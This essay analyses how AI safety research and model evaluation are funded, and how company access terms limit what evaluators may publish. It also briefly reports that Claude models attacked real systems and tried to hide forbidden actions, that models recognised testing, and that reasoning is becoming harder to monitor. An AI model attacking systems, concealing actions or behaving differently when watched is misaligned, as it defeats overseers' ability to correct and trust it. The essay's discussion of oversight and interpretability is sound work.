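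The result suggests that a funder who publishes a list of topics mostly attracts people who already work on something similar. But Myers studied established biologists, who may have spent years building a laboratory around one organism or method. An AI researcher can often start on a new question with the same code and rented chips, so changing direction may be much cheaper. Because the method compares topics rather than motives, it could also count a scientist who described old work in new words to win a grant as someone who had changed topics.

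Medicine has the best evidence on what gets reported. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than independent ones to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the independent studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

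Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of quality, and did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. Any bias probably comes from choices these checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of its rival. But companies may also fund mainly the trials they expect to succeed, which could explain some of the difference in results without bias.

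*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) came closer to isolating the decision to publish, because it started from trials that companies had registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared as failures. Journals may have rejected some of the failures, but doctors saw a misleading record either way. An AI company could create the same problem by paying for ten safety tests and publishing only the seven that its model passed.

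### Are money and attention out of step in AI safety?

One dataset on the genealogy of AI safety covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including 79 grants worth $764 million. It compares the grants for each topic with the number of papers on it in a large preprint archive, and the two don't match. Interpretability has the widest gap, with 657 papers in 2025, up from 69 in 2021, but only $1.04 million in grants over the whole period. It has about 37 times as many papers as it would if every topic produced the same number per dollar. Governance, agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised agents) and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge) have fewer papers than they would at that uniform rate.

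The figure for interpretability greatly understates its funding. The dataset leaves out what AI companies spend on their own teams and counts investment in startups separately, so the figure excludes Goodfire's $207 million. About $38 million would close the 37-fold gap. Thirty interpretability researchers would cost that much in a year at Anthropic's average staff cost in the third quarter of 2026.

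The list also has only 79 grants for more than two decades, while Coefficient Giving's technical safety money went to over 200 recipients or projects in 2025 alone. Another $84 million in the dataset has no specific topic, mostly because it is recorded only as general support for technical safety, and some of it may have paid for interpretability. Many interpretability papers also come from university groups whose salaries and computers aren't counted in any safety budget.

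The figures for other topics have similar problems. Recorded funding for evaluations rose from zero before 2024 to about $97 million, but roughly two thirds of that is the stated budgets of Canadian, Australian and EU government bodies, which also do other work. Governance may look overfunded because policy researchers often publish on their institutes' websites, and a count of preprints misses those publications.

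A more reliable pattern is that papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, although the dataset lists no grants for the topic. AI companies wanted the method for their products, so researchers didn't need a safety donor to work on it. A topic that helps sell chatbots can therefore grow quickly without donations, but we can't infer from this how much a topic with no commercial use would grow if donors paid for it.

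The dataset can't show whether money caused any of these trends, and its compiler describes the explanations offered for them as interpretation. The collapse of FTX would make a better test, because some groups lost promised grants in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to their research. Someone could compare what they published over the next three years with the work of similar groups that kept their funding. The Alignment Project could at first pay for only about half of its most promising applications. If some of the other promising applicants never got funding, comparing them with the funded ones would show how much the money changed what they worked on.

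Most of the evidence that safety researchers adapt their proposals to funders concerns how they organise themselves. Resolution's founders give easier fundraising as one reason for building a single large group, and Luthien's founders say it became a company partly because its incubator wouldn't take nonprofits. Neither case shows that anyone changed a research question to please a funder.

It is also hard to tell when researchers leave a topic for lack of funding. Work on agent foundations declined after 2020 as donors became more interested in experiments on real language models. But language models had also become much more capable, which gave researchers a good reason to study them regardless of who funded the work. MIRI, the main institute for agent foundations, turned to communications and policy in 2024 because it no longer expected technical research to succeed in time.

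Resolution may provide better evidence over the next few years. Until now, mathematicians who wanted to work on alignment theory had few places to go, because the field had no large organisation. If many theorists join now that one donor is offering high salaries, lack of money was probably part of what kept them away. But AI has also become much better at mathematics over the same period, which makes theory more attractive in itself and could also explain why they joined.

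### Has research inside AI companies become too narrow?

Resolution gives two main reasons for staying outside AI companies. The first is that most safety research there "has collapsed into too few total bets, most of which are purely empirical". A company might promise a new researcher freedom to pursue theory, but the urgent problems of the next model would be hard to ignore. The second is the freedom to speak out if alignment turns out to be very hard.

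Resolution does not support its claim with a count of projects. Irving has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the claim comes partly from experience, but Resolution also has an interest in persuading donors that companies are neglecting its subject. It admits that it could also become too uniform. To prevent this, it plans to give a handful of research directors substantial control over their own hiring and topics, and it will publish its results unless they could be dangerous.

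Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had already defended a similar narrowing before Resolution existed. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why their team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now pick problems that directly stand in the way of AI going well, prefer those their team is especially well placed to solve, and use experiments to check their progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites as an influential example Anthropic's study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. A researcher trying to stop a model from behaving differently in tests should find out within months if the work is going wrong, whereas one who spends ten years on a complete theory may never find out.

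Anthropic's interpretability team made much the same change a year later. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work. It now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science on how models think and generalise.

The team's stated reason is that Anthropic needs interpretability now. Claude models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey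 adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text work well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on them.

These are good reasons, and none of them is about revenue. But Anthropic's position still affects the team's priorities, because the team largely has to explain the failures of Anthropic's own models. An institute with ten years of secure funding might have seen the same evidence and kept a few people on the older goal. Two rival companies reached similar conclusions, which supports Resolution's complaint that their research is becoming more alike. It could equally mean that both teams learned the same lesson, especially since Google DeepMind's team had already published negative results from one of the field's main tools.

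Employers' power over research topics is much easier to show when managers reassign people. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after dozens of technical staff had already moved. Those 100 equal about a sixth of the number of technical safety researchers counted worldwide in September 2025, though some will work on security rather than alignment. No donor could have moved so many skilled people so quickly, but Anthropic could also move them back.

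### Who pays the evaluators?

METR runs on donations. *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, a profile in El Destape, reports that METR raised $71 million in six months and says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or their staff. The companies do give it free access to their models and the tokens for its tests.

Apollo Research relies on investors and sales as well as donors, so it needs customers but doesn't need a good relationship with any one donor. If it published a harsh report on OpenAI, it could lose future work there, or it could impress other buyers by showing that it is independent. There is no good evidence yet on which effect is stronger.

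Transluce, a nonprofit that also evaluates models, is somewhere in between. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees. These donations had no conditions attached, and neither company paid Transluce anything. Transluce will accept payment for evaluations if both sides disclose it, but it had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. Disclosure lets readers judge the conflict but doesn't remove it, because Transluce would lose almost a third of its income if Anthropic's staff took offence at a report and stopped giving.

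Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or depend on it for money. Goodfire has the opposite conflict of interest, because it took investment from Anthropic and now examines models for Anthropic's main rival.

Freedom from company money doesn't guarantee a good evaluation, but METR, which relies on donations, has criticised a company that gave it access. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. This one review can't show that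 donations made METR more willing to criticise, since nobody knows what an evaluator paid by Anthropic would have written.

### What evaluators may publish

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies at first wanted considerable control over what the evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks and now plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need approval to publish. Those at the next level get more information and don't need approval, though Anthropic can still remove some details. METR, at the highest level, has similar rights to publish and access close to an employee's.

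OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. METR's agreement covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The table compares three of the agreements the two companies made.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
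| Access | Much like Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, records and staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
| What the company may cut | Narrowly defined details | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
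| Other limits | No veto over findings | Anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Can publicly question a cut | Can explain how cuts and refusals affected its conclusions | Can list refused requests and explain how restrictions affected its conclusions |

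Transluce's agreement with OpenAI has the clearest effect on what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will study at least one model available only within OpenAI, but aren't allowed to publish results about it. If that model deceived them, the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would include the finding, and the public version would omit it. The contract itself forbids publication, so no statistics are needed to show cause. OpenAI isn't paying Transluce for the work, so the restriction comes from OpenAI's control over access rather than from a fee.

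Apollo's terms are better in one important way. OpenAI can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the text Mowshowitz quotes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to the agreement. But OpenAI can cut the evidence for a conclusion, which leaves readers to take Apollo's word for it.

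OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems first, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes such a period. A delay makes sense for a flaw that a criminal could exploit, but less sense for a finding that a model was trained in a way that rewards deception, since outsiders can't exploit that directly and a long delay could hide it until after the model's release.

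Critics say OpenAI has broken a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to speak to staff. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

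Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. It notes that researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they found less reliable than people. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also object to the new terms. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information while working with outsiders on safety. Fair or not, the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to speak to an evaluator.

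Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. But it will probably learn more from its six weeks inside OpenAI than it could from outside, and it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access.

OpenAI has accepted a more open arrangement before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could state that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, which readers of Transluce's report won't be able to assume.

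### When donors own shares in the companies

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main funders, gave up any personal profit from Anthropic when they moved their stake into a nonprofit, which KSL reports they haven't named. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a smaller one remains if the nonprofit still holds the shares and supports causes the couple care about. For example, if it held $1 billion of Anthropic stock, a study that cut the share price by 5% would cost those causes $50 million, probably far more than the study itself would cost.

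Outsiders can't check who controls the shares or whether the nonprofit plans to sell them unless they know which nonprofit it is. Coefficient Giving's default is to donate its own shares in companies to a malaria charity. This creates less of a conflict of interest, because the charity doesn't decide who gets grants to study those companies.

Moskovitz isn't the only large donor in this position. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. METR has a rule against taking money from AI companies' staff, but the rule doesn't cover every fortune made from those companies' shares. Schmidt Sciences, one of METR's funders, gives away money from a fortune made at Google, and METR evaluates Google's models.

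These donors have nevertheless supported some of the industry's harshest critics. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety in 2024, two years before the centre organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Tallinn's fund has supported MIRI, which wants companies to stop building more powerful AI. These grants are evidence against the worry that donors with Anthropic shares refuse to fund its opponents. But researchers may still avoid proposing studies that they guess a donor wouldn't like.

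This conflict of interest will grow as Anthropic's staff start giving away their shares. An evaluator that refuses their money, as METR does, will turn down some of the people most interested in its work, but one that accepts it could eventually get most of its income from people whose wealth depends on the company it examines. Selling the shares early through a donor-advised fund would reduce both this conflict and the risk from a crash. The donors would still have friends at the company and might still own other shares, but the evaluator's grant would no longer depend on Anthropic's share price.

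### Which remedies would help?

Having several funders helps when one of them dislikes a project. It helps much less when the funders share donors, as FAR.AI's partly do, or when they all own shares in the same companies. A group with several funders should therefore ask where each one's money comes from.

Pooled funds let donors pay for research without choosing the projects. OpenAI helped to pay for the Alignment Project on these terms, so a researcher could use that money to criticise OpenAI without having to ask the company for it. OpenAI can still decline to contribute next time, and knowing this puts pressure on the people who run the pool. Contributions promised for five years would weaken this pressure and let the pool offer long grants of the kind that seemed to work for HHMI.

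A levy would go further, because a company couldn't withdraw its money after a bad report. A charge of 0.44% on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $71 million, as much as METR collected in its six months of fundraising. A public body could then assign evaluators to companies, which would deal with the objection that Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own. That choice might matter most when a model is dangerous and the company is under heavy pressure to release it. US drug reviews are a precedent, since fees from drug companies cover much of their cost. But companies would lobby over the rate, and evaluators would gain from the industry's growth if their budget rose with AI revenue.

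None of these remedies gives an evaluator the right to publish. That right depends more on the terms of access than on the source of the money, and better terms cost very little. In October, METR proposed that companies let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose limits on their access and anything removed from a report. Evaluators could also borrow another practice from medicine and register each test publicly before running it, so that readers would notice if a result never appeared.

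According to Mathur, Dario Amodei wants a law requiring companies to admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Such a law should also limit how long a company can delay publication of an evaluator's findings, and let someone outside the company settle disputes over what to cut from them. At present, an evaluator has to negotiate those terms with the company it is about to examine, and the company can choose a different evaluator.
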